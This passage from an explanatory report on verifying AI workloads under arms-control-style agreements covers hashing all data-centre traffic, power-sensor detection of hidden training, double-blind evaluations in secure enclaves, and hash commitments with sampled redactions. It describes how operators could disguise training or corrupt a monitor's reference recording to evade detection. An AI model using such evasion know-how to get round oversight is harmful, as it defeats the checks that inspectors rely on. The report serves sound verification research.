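Rerunning declared work cannot reveal work that the operator left out of its log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device to narrow that gap. The device would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and send inspectors a hash, a short code computed from the data, for everything that passed. Inspectors would later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If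 the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing it. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Reading a chip's power supply

A chip draws current in different patterns when it trains a model and when it runs one, and an inspector's own sensor can record these patterns without relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one high-end chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models.

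They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise against detection software trained on the other three. The software caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect a telltale step in training raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so cheating was slower even when it went undetected.

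Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. On one chip, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine or filter them.

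The monitor learns from a recording of permitted work, so its accuracy depends on that recording. If the recording leaves out legitimate work, constant alarms reveal the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording, the monitor can miss later training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely. The trial also used a very small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise to evade the monitor.

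### A secret model and a secret test

An outside evaluator wants to hide its test questions so that a developer cannot train a model to pass, and the developer wants to hide the model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) put both into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Each side first checks a signed code that identifies the software running inside. Both then upload their secrets and approve the test. The enclave releases the agreed result and shuts down.

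The trial published in November 2026 used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions, on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own questions. A 2024 trial with Britain's institute and Anthropic had used only an obsolete model and five sample questions. The 2026 trial was the first to protect both a company's commercial model and another organisation's private test.

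The trial still required some trust. Removing Google's proprietary software would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators accepted that they could not inspect all the code. The design also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not conspire against the user. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. That may satisfy an evaluator that trusts Google, but it would not satisfy a rival government. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

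The computing overhead was under 5%. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review took more effort. Two defence ministries would probably find both harder.

### What insiders can report

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple and well precedented, but are unsure how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A frontier training project employs many people, while a small military unit that modifies a targeting program may need only a few. Someone who reports the unit to foreign inspectors could also face prosecution at home unless national law protects such reports.

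| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Feasible for new chips | Chips already sold, and small hidden sites |
| Data-centre inspections | Usable now | Labour; presence of chips does not show their use |
| Rerunning samples | Works in laboratory tests | Covers only declared work; needs a trusted computing centre |
| Hashing all traffic | Design only | Misses any data centre without the device |
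| Power sensors | Tested on single chips | False alarms at scale; corrupted reference recordings |
| Secure hardware | Piloted between cooperating organisations | Trust in the chip maker and cloud provider |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Small, loyal teams |

### What a published hash can prove

In the invented alliance of A, B and C, suppose A has run 200 tests of its network detector by the day the pilot starts in January. Each test record gives the type of attack, the version of the detector and the result. A does not want to share the records yet because they show which attacks get through. It can still give its partners a cryptographic commitment to each record that day and reveal the records later.

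With a good hash function, changing one character of a file gives an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. For each record r, A picks a long random number s, called a salt, and publishes

c = H(r, s)

where H is the hash function. The salt is necessary because the records are easy to guess. Without it, B could write out "stolen password, version 1, missed" and "stolen password, version 1, caught", hash both and see which one matched. When A eventually reveals r and s, B computes the hash again and compares it with the code from January.

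Suppose an official in A, embarrassed by an intrusion in June, changes record 57 from "missed" to "caught". B will discover the change when A reveals the record, because its code will not match the one B holds. A also cannot drop the record without B noticing, since B holds 200 codes and would find one with no matching record. If A withholds 60 records for security reasons, B knows which ones are missing.

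But a hash only fixes what A claimed on a certain day, whether or not the claim was true. If a tester wrote "caught" in January about an attack that the detector had missed, the false record will still match its hash. The hashes will also match if A ran 230 tests and committed only to the 200 with the best results. A could make omissions harder by agreeing on the list of tests with its partners beforehand, so that a missing result would stand out. It could make false results harder by letting an officer from B watch some of the tests.

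### Why redactions need sampling too

Suppose now that 10 of the 200 records are false. B picks 30 at random and repeats those tests on the same version of the detector, and for the moment assume that it recognises any false record it checks. As with the buildings in a challenge inspection, B misses all ten only if every one is among the 170 records it left unchecked. The probability of that is

(170/200) × (169/199) × … × (161/191) ≈ 0.19

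B therefore finds at least one false record about 81% of the time. It would have to check 51 records to reach 95%. If repeating a test exposed only half of the false records, B would find at least one about 55% of the time by checking 30.

If A can redact 60 records of its own choosing, it can include all ten false records among them. The remaining 140 are then all true, so B's chance of finding a false one falls to zero, even if it checks every record it can see.

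| Arrangement | Chance of finding a false record |
|---|---|
| B checks 30 of all 200 records | 81% |
| A lottery picks 60 to redact, and B checks 30 of the rest | 81% |
| A picks 60 to redact, including the ten false ones, and B checks 30 of the rest | 0% |
| As above, but an examiner also opens 9 of the 60 | 83% |

Redactions do harm when A chooses them knowing which records are false. The lottery shows that the number of redactions does no harm by itself. But A cannot sensibly redact by lottery, because it needs to protect the records that would help an attacker. Those may well be the records it would most like to make look better, such as the tests on stolen passwords.

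Someone other than A therefore has to sample the redacted records as well. This could be an examiner whom both sides trust, or B's own experts under managed access, who would read the records in a secure room in A and take no copies away. Opening nine of the 60 would check 15%, the same share as 30 out of 200. The examiner or experts would report only whether each record matched its code and whether the test gave the same result again. A would reveal nine sensitive records to one or two people and keep the other 51 secret.

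Neither side should be able to steer the choice of records. A and B could each commit to a secret random number, reveal both at the same time and use the sum to select the sample. They should do this only after A has fixed its redactions, or A could move the false records out of the sample.

A secure enclave might eventually replace the examiner. B's program would rerun the redacted tests inside the enclave and release only the number of failures. This would be an information barrier for software, but A and B would still have to trust whoever made the chip.

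### Which methods reach deployed military AI

Methods built around large data centres would miss a small system such as A's detector, and a drone's software might run on a chip much like those in consumer products. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors out of their analysis. Chip records, satellite searches and power sensors in data centres therefore suit an agreement on training frontier models, but they would reveal little about most software that armed forces already use.

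Military frontier models fall in between. Baker and colleagues think that security features inside chips and taps on the data passing between chips might cover even small deployments of these models, because both show in detail what each chip is doing. They doubt that power sensors would, because a small deployment's power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

Commitments, repeated tests, secure enclaves and managed access can work for a system of any size, because they check a particular program and its test records. An ally can use them on a targeting aid as easily as on a chatbot. The ally would also have to confirm that the program in service is the one that passed the tests, which is the software version of the initialization problem. B could check this by comparing hashes after every update. If A runs the detector remotely, B has no files to hash and would need a signed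 report from secure hardware. A system that keeps learning in service would no longer match its tested version, so the partners would have to freeze it between tests.

All of these checks need the owner's cooperation, which makes them more useful between allies than between rivals. A rival could let inspectors test one version of a targeting program, pass every check honestly, and run a different version on computers it never declared.
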